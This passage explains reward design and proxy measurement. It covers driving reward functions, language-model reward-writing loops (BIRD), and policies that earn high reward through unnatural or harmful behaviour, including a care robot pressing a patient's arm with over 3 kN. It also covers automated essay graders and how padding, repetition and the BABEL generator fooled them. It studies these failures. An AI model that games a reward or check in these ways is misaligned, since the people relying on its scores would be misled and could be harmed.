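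The most common fault was shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving instead of an outcome. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this, for instance by penalising the car for changing lanes, which would discourage it from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. The racing game researchers noticed the effect in their own car, which didn't take the best line around the track because it always tried to stay in the middle, where the reward was higher.

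The other four checks are for warning signs. The function may leave out an outcome that matters, or count one twice, as when a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both cover the same dent. The paper may not describe the task fully, and only one of the ten did. The last warning sign is tuning by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process had written a function, trained a car on it, and adjusted the function until the car drove acceptably. A function tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time they used, and it gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons.

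A reward function that passes all eight checks is not necessarily good, and Knox and colleagues don't offer a finished one. They show that even progress towards the destination is hard to define. If the score is the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway earns the same on average as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. They say that, as commuters, they would much prefer the second car.

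### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that compares such systems on simulated robots. Most of these systems follow the same loop.

A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. It doesn't see the reward function that came with the simulator, which BIRD calls the reference reward. The system checks that the programs run, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on each one. It then compares the policies and picks the best. Some systems compare them using the benchmark's own measure, while others ask a model that can read images to judge frames from a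 video of the robot. The language model receives feedback on the result and revises the program behind the best policy, and the process repeats.

In BIRD's main comparison, the model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, and most systems trained eight policies in each of five rounds. In one run with a robot arm that had to press a button, eight reward functions passed the initial check, but the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%.

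The loop can find reward functions that train better policies but are no closer to the reference reward that a person wrote for the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures this distance for four systems on ten robot-arm tasks. From the first round to the last, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with how well the policy performed, so comparing candidate programs with the reference is evidently a poor way to choose between them.

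### High scores and strange movements

Two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained robots to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the behaviour they expected.

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Its reference reward for walking combines points for an upright posture, a forward speed near one metre per second and low effort. Of 67 learned policies for walking or crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed their limbs. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The problem therefore lay in the human-written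 reference reward, not in the learning algorithm or the language model's code.

A strange way of walking is a fault only if the designer cares how the robot walks. A more serious fault appeared in Assistax, which simulates robots that care for patients. One policy learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The same policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences.

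Most of the successful policies did not behave this oddly. Of the 75 clips that the raters scored high for completion, 11 scored very low for naturalness.

The table shows how closely the raters' judgements of completion followed the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the judgements and scores put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

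| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark, which rewarded upright, forward movement that they did not regard as walking. On Assistax, they gave higher scores, probably because they could see the robot's arm reach the patient but could not tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place or how hard it pressed. In that case, the benchmark may be the more accurate measure of whether the robot did the job.

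On the highest-scoring clips, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. This is a problem for systems that use a model to judge videos, because the model was least accurate when the system had to choose between policies that were already good.

The evidence from human raters is limited. The only two raters were authors who knew the study's purpose, although they could not see which system had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The 95% interval for the Assistax correlation is wide, from 0.00 to 0.76. The finding about the humanoids is more reliable, because few people would consider hopping backwards a natural way to walk.

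### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

The preference test depends on somebody thinking of a revealing pair of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend it to a whole set of runs and summarise the result in one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the runs from best to worst, and the reward function ranks them by their returns. If there are no ties, the coefficient is:

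(Pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When some runs tie, the formula adjusts the denominator. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the runs being compared have the same starting conditions.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a risky option with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, which is worth 4 points on average. The reward function ranks the risky option above parking, while a person would probably prefer parking. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

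The coefficient depends only on the runs in the ranking. If the penalty for the crash were 100 points instead of 50, the risky option would be worth −1, the two rankings would match and the coefficient would be 1. But this is the function from the earlier example, which favours driving over parking for any car that crashes less than once every 21 km. Detecting that fault would require ranking an option with a much smaller risk of a crash. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a mistake about a crash lowers it no more than a mistake about two nearly identical trips.

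Two small studies suggest that it still helps people. In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They chose the function that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also reported a lower mental workload. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same task measure the researchers used to judge the policies, so the participants had a cleaner guide than a real expert would provide. The results also leave out the time a person would need to rank the runs.

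In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another group of 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers provided the expert preferences by judging pairs of video clips. All the participants could see the returns that their weights gave to the clips in 15 of these pairs, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

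The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small, one person can change the average a lot. The five people without the coefficient had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, which is what we would see if one person's function always worked and the other four never did. Tuning was also slow in both groups. People changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

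Muslimani and colleagues therefore tried to learn the weights directly from the expert's preferences. A learning algorithm can't easily use the coefficient itself, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the order of every pair, and therefore the coefficient, unchanged. Accuracy has the same problem. The researchers replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth curve that rises as the preferred run's return increases relative to the other's. On Lunar Lander, the learned functions reached an average landing rate of 70%, compared with 50% for a standard method of learning from preferences, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The game's built-in reward function reached 100%.

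### Ranking the objectives instead of adding them

Most of these functions add several terms into one number, so enough points for speed can outweigh a loss of safety. Knox and colleagues mention one alternative, in which the agent learns about each objective separately and the designer still has to choose the weights, but does so afterwards. That would help when a cost such as the price of fuel changes.

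*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) ranks the objectives instead. The car estimates a separate return for each objective and starts with the most important one. It discards the actions that do clearly worse on that objective, then uses the next objective to choose among the rest. The ranking can leave two objectives unordered if neither should take priority.

Suppose a designer ranks safety above progress, and a car can brake, continue or overtake. The three actions score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.40 for safety, and 0, 5 and 8 for progress, in made-up figures. If the designer multiplies safety by 5 and adds progress, overtaking wins with 10 points. If the designer multiplies safety by 10 instead, continuing wins with 13.8. With a strict ranking, braking wins because it scores 0.02 higher than continuing for safety, and a car that always follows this rule may never move.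 Abouelazm and colleagues therefore add a tolerance. If safety scores within 0.05 of each other count as equal, the car rules out overtaking and then continues, because that makes more progress than braking.

Their method estimates the range of returns an action might bring, from unlucky outcomes to lucky ones. At each level of luck, it measures how far the action's return falls short of the best return available from any action, then averages these shortfalls. If all the returns for an objective are on one scale, the difference between two actions' average shortfalls equals the difference between their average returns. The comparison therefore gives no extra weight to a rare disaster, although they present the method as a way to avoid reducing the range to a single statistic.

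Abouelazm and colleagues report that their method had higher success rates, fewer collisions and fewer road departures than two baseline methods in CARLA tests. With the ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points of progress are worth one crash, but still has to set the tolerance, which determines how much extra risk the car may ignore to make progress.

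## How an essay grader turns writing into a number

The researchers who wrote reward functions for cars mostly chose the weights themselves, but developers of automated essay graders usually let a statistical procedure choose them. They collect essays that people have already marked, measure features such as length and spelling errors, and find the formula whose scores come closest to the marks. The goal is to measure how well a student writes, which nobody can observe directly. Test designers call a quality like this a construct.

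### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and published his first results in 1966. His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) explains two terms the project had coined. A "trin" is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it. For aptness of word choice, the prox might be the proportion of uncommon words, which a program can find by checking each word against a list of common ones.

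In the project's first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes, including the number of commas and whether the essay had a title. The proxes that correlated most strongly with the teachers' judgements were variation in word length (0.53), average word length (0.51) and use of common words (−0.48). Essay length had a correlation of only 0.32, but it had the largest weight when Page combined the proxes. Together, the proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the judgements.

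Page then took weights from 138 essays and used them to grade another 138. He published the correlations between the computer and four human judges in a table headed "Which One is the Computer?". The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and readers could not tell from the table which judge was the computer.

Page had teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, and the same 30 proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) about as well as those for mechanics (0.69). Critics had expected the computer to fail on creativity. None of the proxes measured original ideas, but they probably predicted the creativity ratings because students whom the teachers found creative also tended to use longer and more varied words. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, so an essay with its sentences shuffled would have scored much the same.

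Page revived the project in the 1990s. According to Education Week (1995), researchers tuned the new program on 1,014 essays from a teacher licensing exam. Page said the aim was to measure the trins, but that "the proxes do a good job, and we're getting closer".

### How regression sets the weights

The usual way to combine proxes is regression, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and human marks. Suppose we have four essays and one prox, word count.

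| Essay | Words | Human mark | Predicted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 2.1 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 2.7 |
| C | 400 | 3 | 3.3 |
| D | 500 | 4 | 3.9 |

The average essay has 350 words and a mark of 3. For each essay, we multiply its distance from the average length by its distance from the average mark, then add the results:

(−150 × −1) + (−50 × 0) + (50 × 0) + (150 × 1) = 300

The squared distances from the average length add up to 50,000, so the weight is 300 / 50,000, or 0.006 points per word. The best formula is 0.9 + 0.006 × words.

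With several proxes, regression finds all the weights at once. Each weight is the predicted difference in marks between two essays that differ by one unit of that prox and match on all the others. The weights don't show why the markers preferred the longer essays, because the weight for length would be 0.006 whether they rewarded length itself or ideas that took more words to explain.

### The features in e-rater

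Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used a grader called e-rater since 1999. The early version used 8 to 12 features, selected from about 50, for each essay question. The formula could therefore differ between questions, and the same feature might raise the score on one and lower it on another.

Attali and Burstein (2004), in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0*, replaced this with a fixed set of 12 features. They first put the features on a common scale by measuring each in standard deviations, a unit of spread. For essay length, one standard deviation was 129 words. The weights below are percentages of the total, and the correlations omit plus and minus signs.

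| Feature | What the program measures | Weight | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Grammatical errors per word | 5% | 0.16 |
| Usage | Errors such as wrong words, per word | 2% | 0.20 |
| Mechanics | Errors such as missing punctuation, per word | 7% | 0.34 |
| Style | Faults such as overused words, per word | 8% | 0.55 |
| Organisation | How many of eight expected parts are present | 21% | 0.65 |
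| Development | Average length of the parts | 12% | 0.17 |
| Word variety | Different words as a share of all words | 4% | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary level | How rare the words are | 7% | 0.50 |
| Word length | Average number of letters | 8% | 0.32 |
| Closest score level | The mark whose sample essays use the most similar words | 3% | 0.22 |
| Similarity to top essays | How closely the words match those in the best essays | 3% | 0.32 |
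| Essay length | Number of words | 20% | 0.78 |

Some of these measurements take a lot of computation. To find grammatical errors, the program looks for pairs of neighbouring words that are much rarer in edited text than expected. To measure organisation, it labels parts of the essay and looks for a thesis, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion.

For the two comparisons with sample essays, the program gives each word a weight. It divides the word's count by the count of the essay's most frequent word, then multiplies the result by log(*N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of sample essays and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every sample essay gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero. The program then measures how similar the weighted words are to those in essays at each score level. This can detect words common in good answers, but not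 whether the essay's claims are true.

Regression set the relative weights of the first eleven features. Attali and Burstein set the weight of essay length themselves because regression would have made it very large. Length still seems to have influenced the weights of other features. Human graders gave lower marks to essays with a higher share of different words, probably because longer essays tend to score higher and repeat more words. As a result, the formula gave essays a little credit for repeating words.

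*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a revised version with ten features, which no longer include essay length or word variety. Organisation and development generally had the highest weights, and the two comparisons with sample essays made up only 15% of the total on average. Organisation is based on the number of parts in the essay, and development on their average length. Multiplying the two gives roughly the number of words, so together these features still follow length, although main points after the third earn no credit. Length also affects the error rates, because the program adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. An essay with no errors therefore gets a rate of 0.5% if it has 200 words and 0.17% if it has 600.

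People can set the weights instead. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett object that regression picks the weights that best predict the marks of one group of readers, and that the features usually lack a detailed link to any theory of good writing. For an earlier report on the same project, Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005) had ten writing experts suggest weights for e-rater's features. The choice of weights can affect some groups more than others. Attali found that TOEFL essays from Asia scored higher than others on organisation and lower on grammar, usage and mechanics, so shifting weight between organisation and the other three would change how those students ranked.

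### What a longer essay is worth

An invented formula with three features shows what a student could do with such a grader. Suppose regression on marked essays gives:

Score = 0.5 + 0.006 × words + 0.8 × (average word length − 4) − 0.1 × errors

One student writes an honest essay. Another pads an essay with repetition and long words, and runs a spelling checker.

| | Honest essay | Points | Padded essay | Points |
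|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| Words | 350 | 2.1 | 600 | 3.6 |
| Average word length | 4.5 letters | 0.4 | 5.5 letters | 1.2 |
| Errors | 4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 2.6 | | 5.3 |

More than half of the 2.7-point gap comes from length. Writing about 167 more words adds one point, regardless of content. If the honest student corrected all four errors, the score would rise by 0.4, the same as adding 67 words.

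Good editing can lower the score. If the honest student cut a repetitive 100-word paragraph containing two of the errors, the essay would lose 0.6 points for length and regain 0.2 for the errors, so the score would fall to 2.2. A student who practised with this grader would learn to leave the paragraph in.

The real e-rater is harder to exploit than this because it uses error rates instead of counts, stops giving credit for extra main points, and flags some strange essays for a person to read. But its score is also a weighted sum of features, so a change that improves a feature raises the score even if the writing doesn't get better.

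### Measuring agreement

Developers usually judge a grader by its agreement with human markers on the same essays. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − [Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*(*i*, *j*)] / [Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*(*i*, *j*)]

*O*(*i*, *j*) is the share of essays that got mark *i* from the first marker and mark *j* from the second. *E*(*i*, *j*) is the share we would expect if we shuffled the second marker's marks among the essays. Both sums cover every possible pair of marks. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

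Suppose one marker gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 1, 2, 4 and 4. They differ by one point on one essay, so the average squared difference is 0.25. If we pair each of the first marker's marks with each of the second's, the average squared difference is 3. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25 / 3, or about 0.92. Ordinary kappa, which counts a one-point difference as a complete disagreement, would be about 0.67.

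### The 2012 contest

In April 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented a study based on a contest sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and the University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Perelman (2024) calls for the study's retraction in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*.

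The contest used 22,029 pieces of student writing, in eight sets from six American states. Nine companies, including ETS and Pearson, tuned their scoring engines on part of each set and then scored 4,343 test pieces whose marks they hadn't seen. The table gives the agreement between the two human markers and the nine engines' median agreement with the final mark. Set 2 has two rows because its markers gave one mark for content and style and another for language conventions.

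| Essay set | Source of the final mark | Weighted kappa, two people | Weighted kappa, median engine | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both marks combined | 0.73 | 0.78 | 64% | 44% |
| 2, content and style | First marker | 0.80 | 0.70 | 76% | 68% |
| 2, conventions | First marker | 0.76 | 0.66 | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | Higher mark | 0.77 | 0.72 | 72% | 69% |
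| 4 | Higher mark | 0.85 | 0.76 | 76% | 65% |
| 5 | Higher mark | 0.74 | 0.81 | 59% | 68% |
| 6 | Higher mark | 0.74 | 0.76 | 63% | 64% |
| 7 | Both marks combined | 0.72 | 0.77 | 28% | 12% |
| 8 | Both marks combined | 0.61 | 0.68 | 29% | 16% |

The median engine did better than the two people in five of the nine rows on weighted kappa, but in only two on exact agreement.

Perelman's most serious objection is that the study compared human markers with each other but compared engines with the final mark. In sets 3 to 6, the final mark was the higher of the two human marks. An engine could learn to round up when an essay fell between two marks, while the human markers had no reason to. In set 5, for example, the two markers averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the final marks averaged 2.51, and the engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

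Combined marks probably helped the engines on weighted kappa too, since two people's errors partly cancel out and leave a steadier target. But combined marks made exact agreement harder. In set 1, each person chose from six marks, while the engines had to predict a total between 2 and 12.

Set 2 gives the cleanest comparison because the first marker alone decided the final mark, so we can compare the second marker and the engines with the same person. The second marker's agreement with the first reached weighted kappas of 0.80 and 0.76, and no engine exceeded 0.74 on either.

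Perelman also argues that much of the material wasn't really essay writing. Responses in five of the eight sets averaged between 99 and 173 words, and markers scored sets 3 to 6 on how well students understood a text. One question asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable points. Perelman thinks he could score those answers well by counting key words. The organisers had also removed the paragraph breaks from every essay, which made it impossible to judge how the paragraphs fitted together.

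The study reported no tests of statistical significance. With nine engines, nine rows and five measures, it made 405 comparisons, and Perelman warns that some high figures could be luck. This objection applies more to the best engine in each row than to the median. Perelman doesn't run significance tests either, and he says the evidence that people were more reliable is inconclusive. The figures suggest that the engines came fairly close to human agreement on ordinary student writing, but not that they matched it.

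### When writers aim at the features

Even perfect agreement in such a contest would be weak evidence of how a grader performs once students write for it. Suppose human markers give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the invented formula gives exactly the same scores. Weighted kappa is 1. The student who wrote the weakest essay then adds 500 words of repetition, which raises its score under the same formula by 3 points, to 5. The human mark stays at 2, so kappa falls to 0.10.

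In a contest with thousands of essays, one padded essay would barely change kappa. It therefore gives no warning before students start padding, and little warning when only a few do. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a relationship found in unmanipulated data may not hold once the scores matter.

We also can't use agreement with human markers to tell which of several formulas would be safest. In 2004, Attali and Burstein tried different weights for essay length on essays from the GMAT, a business school admissions test. When they raised length from 20% to 50% of the total weight, ordinary kappa stayed at 0.38 on one type of question and fell from 0.46 to 0.44 on the other. The two formulas agree with human markers almost equally well on honest essays, but padding would raise scores far more under the 50% formula.

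Attali and Burstein wrote in 2006 that a grader that considered only essay length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other, but that such a system would clearly not be valid. They also cited the objection, which Page and a colleague had described in 1995, that computers may succeed only with essays written in good faith. They knew of only one published study that had tested this objection directly.

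### Messick's two threats to validity

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. It may leave out part of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. The delivery robot's score had both faults, because it had no term for pedestrians and gave points for driving in a loop.

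The invented essay formula leaves out whether the claims are true and whether one follows from another. It also gives points for padding, which is irrelevant. To fix an omission, the developer has to find a new feature. The developer can lower the weight of an irrelevant feature, but this may also remove useful information. For example, average word length partly reflects a student's vocabulary, but rewarding it counts against a student who picks a short word because it is the right one.

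Attali and Burstein say that their features don't cover every important aspect of writing. ETS has since tried to fill some of the gaps with features that measure how coherent an essay is and how well it uses its sources, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) list in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They still expected e-rater to give high scores to computer-generated nonsense with rare words and correct grammar. Every added feature is another proxy for good writing, and a student may find a way to score higher on it without writing better.

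### The case for machine graders

Cost is the main argument for these systems. Attali and Burstein call the expense and effort of marking the greatest obstacle to using written answers in large tests. If a school system can't pay people to mark essays, it may use multiple-choice questions instead, which leave out even more of what writing involves. Attali and Burstein report that in a trial of the SAT, multiple-choice writing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with essay scores, after adjusting for the random variation in each set of scores. The adjusted correlation between e-rater and human markers was 0.93, even though they scored different essays by the same students. An automated grader can also comment on a draft within moments, so students can practise more often than a teacher could mark their work.

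Machine graders are consistent too. A program gives the same essay the same score every time, while people get tired and disagree. Attali and Burstein measured consistency across essays by comparing the scores of two essays from each of nearly 2,000 American school students. The correlation between a student's two scores was 0.60 for e-rater, 0.50 for a single human marker and 0.58 for the average of two markers. But the lengths of a student's two essays had a correlation of 0.56, so consistency doesn't prove that a score measures writing ability.

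Human markers also tend to give longer essays higher marks. In the ten groups of essays that Attali and Burstein examined in 2004, the correlation between length and the average human mark ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Part of this may be fair, because, as Cahill and colleagues point out, people who write well under time pressure tend to write more. A correlation can't separate that ability from a marker's preference for longer essays, and a program fitted to the marks will copy both.

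The program's bias toward length is at least easier to inspect and change. ETS can look up the weight on length and lower it, while telling human markers to ignore length may have little effect. But a human marker can notice that an essay is padded with repetition without anyone having written a rule for it.

Some testing programmes have therefore used both human and automated scoring. For the GMAT, one person and the e-rater program each scored every essay, so a person still read any padded essay that e-rater scored highly. Australia planned to use automated scoring for the writing section of its national school tests by 2020, but postponed it indefinitely after public criticism.

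## How essay graders were fooled and how test makers answered

### Writers who set out to fool e-rater

ETS tested the good-faith objection in 2001, seven years before it began using e-rater to mark the GRE. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write essays that would trick the program. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing tests. The researchers gave them a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words that affected its scores. For each exam question, they asked participants for one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower.

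Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) summarize the results in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. Two trained readers marked each of the 63 essays from 1 to 6 without knowing what the writer had intended. The readers' marks correlated at 0.82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs. The table covers the essays that e-rater scored wrongly in the direction the writer had predicted.

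| Difference from the readers' average | Essays that scored too high | Essays that scored too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more | 3 | 0 |
| At least 2 points but under 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 26 of 30 attempts | 10 of 24 attempts |

The writers found it much easier to raise e-rater's mark than to lower it, though e-rater may have marked all these essays more generously than the readers did. The half-point differences mean little, because the two readers gave the same mark to only 52% of the essays. The eight essays that e-rater overrated by two points or more are harder to dismiss.

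Repetition, the crudest trick, produced the largest gaps. Some writers repeated the same paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph with a new first sentence, a few different key words and the remaining sentences in another order. Essays that rambled or argued badly also scored well if they used relevant words and complex sentences. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement against machine scoring from an American association of English teachers, adds that some essays with e-rater's top mark agreed with the question instead of analysing it. E-rater underrated some essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

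Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might mark inaccurately if it were the only marker on an important exam. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a shorter piece with the same title, report that later versions flag repeated paragraphs and send the essay to human markers. This dealt with the crudest trick, but the flag doesn't catch a rambling essay that uses the right vocabulary without repeating paragraphs. ETS also kept a human marker for every essay when it introduced e-rater for the GRE in 2008.

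### Fluent nonsense from a program

Defenders of automated graders could still reply that these writers were experts who knew how e-rater worked. According to Perelman's *BABEL Generator*, defenders had long argued that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. In 2014 Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, tested this argument with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman. They wrote a program called BABEL (Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator) that produced nonsense essays, and submitted the essays to several graders.

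A user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL writes an essay around them. The team has not described its method in detail, but Cahill and colleagues note that it builds on the Dada Engine, which generates random text from a grammar, a set of sentence patterns with gaps and the words that can fill them. The patterns are visible in the published samples. An essay about careers and another about holidays both contain the phrase "has not, and in all likelihood never will be", and both use "The reply to this query is that" to answer a question. Long, rare words fill the gaps, so one essay includes a question about why a holiday is "so boisterous to gluttony".

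The BABEL Generator uses real words in sentences that look grammatical at a glance. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains that the team worked largely from Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater's features and needed only four weekly meetings to finish the program.

All four graders that the team could get access to gave the essays high scores. The graders were e-rater, LightSide, My Access (a classroom version of the commercial grader IntelliMetric) and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. Pearson had refused in 2012 to let Perelman try its grader, saying he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

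The most detailed figures are for e-rater. ETS sold practice GRE essay tests online, and Perelman paid to submit BABEL's essays. He published the marks for 38 of them, which averaged 5.3 out of 6, with none below 4. The table groups the essays by length.

| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
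| 950 to 999 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

BABEL's essays are normally about 500 words long. To get a longer one, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random.

BABEL generated all the essays, so differences in writers' skill can't explain why the longer ones scored higher. Perelman didn't assign the lengths at random, and 38 essays is a small sample, but it is hard to see what could have improved, other than length, when he mixed two pieces of gibberish together.

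The practice site also returned comments, which praised nonsense essays for taking "a clear and insightful position on the issue". Perelman later repeated the demonstration for NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and BABEL's essay again got the top mark. Perelman helped create BABEL, so this was not an independent check.

### How ETS detects BABEL

In the largest replication, Cahill and colleagues at ETS entered keywords from 100 exam questions into BABEL and collected 106,239 essays. The questions came from five writing tasks across a graduate school test, a test for future teachers and a test of English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays 4 or 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version, with new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many marks to 3. But the marks didn't change on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources, and Perelman points out that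 nearly all the essays for that task still got a 5. Cahill and colleagues accept that the new marks were still much higher than the essays deserved.

They then compared BABEL's essays with genuine ones, feature by feature. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic they used is 0 if two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. For vocabulary rarity, it was 1.00 on all five tasks, and for word length it was at least 0.97. For mechanical errors such as misspellings, it was only 0.21 to 0.37, because good students, like BABEL, make few of them.

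BABEL's essays scored well even though they were extremely unusual. E-rater adds up weighted measurements, so a vocabulary rarer than almost any student's earns more points. A detector can use the same measurement but treat an extreme value as suspicious.

The ETS detector is a random forest, which consists of many decision trees that each classify an essay from its features and then vote. The researchers trained it on about 165,000 essays, roughly half of them BABEL's, and tested it on another 41,260, all of which it classified correctly. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90. (The paper's abstract gives 76, the figure for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had given 58 of the 90 a zero or no mark, 31 a mark of 1, and one a mark of 2.

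That is about one flag for every 4,800 real essays. A false alarm does little harm in a major exam, because the flag only sends the essay to another person. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about other kinds of nonsense, because the BABEL essays in the test came from the same generator and the same exam questions as those in the training data.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure. Language-processing software can represent each word as a list of numbers, here 300 of them, so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. A formula called cosine similarity gives a high value for related words and one near 0 for unrelated words. The researchers averaged this value over every pair of content words in an essay. For an essay with only the content words "snow", "ski" and "gluttony", whose three pairs have similarities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the average would be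 about 0.17.

On four of the tasks, BABEL's essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 and genuine essays between 0.114 and 0.135, with little overlap. On the task with two sources, BABEL's essays averaged 0.093 and genuine ones 0.103, and many genuine essays fell in BABEL's range. In principle, this measure could also catch nonsense written in plain words. The researchers point out that asking why a holiday is "so rowdy to greed" makes no more sense than BABEL's version.

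Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside ETS could reproduce their exact results, because the data and software are proprietary. Perelman says ETS will now give him access to e-rater only if he agrees to let the company review his publications and remove references to it. He says ETS denied that this was censorship.

### Nonsense and ordinary candidates

Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an exam. He had built BABEL to show that an essay could score well without meaning anything. Students could use milder versions of its methods by memorising long words and padding their sentences. A detector trained on BABEL would almost certainly miss a student who added a few dozen memorised words to an otherwise ordinary essay.

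Cahill and colleagues don't really dispute this. They say that no student is likely to write like BABEL and that an essay with only some nonsense in it would be harder to detect. They and Perelman still disagree about how much the milder version raises scores. They cite a 2014 experiment in which Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He is right, but a student in a timed exam may not manage many more. The experiment tested a very small change and BABEL an extreme one, so neither shows how much a well-coached student could gain.

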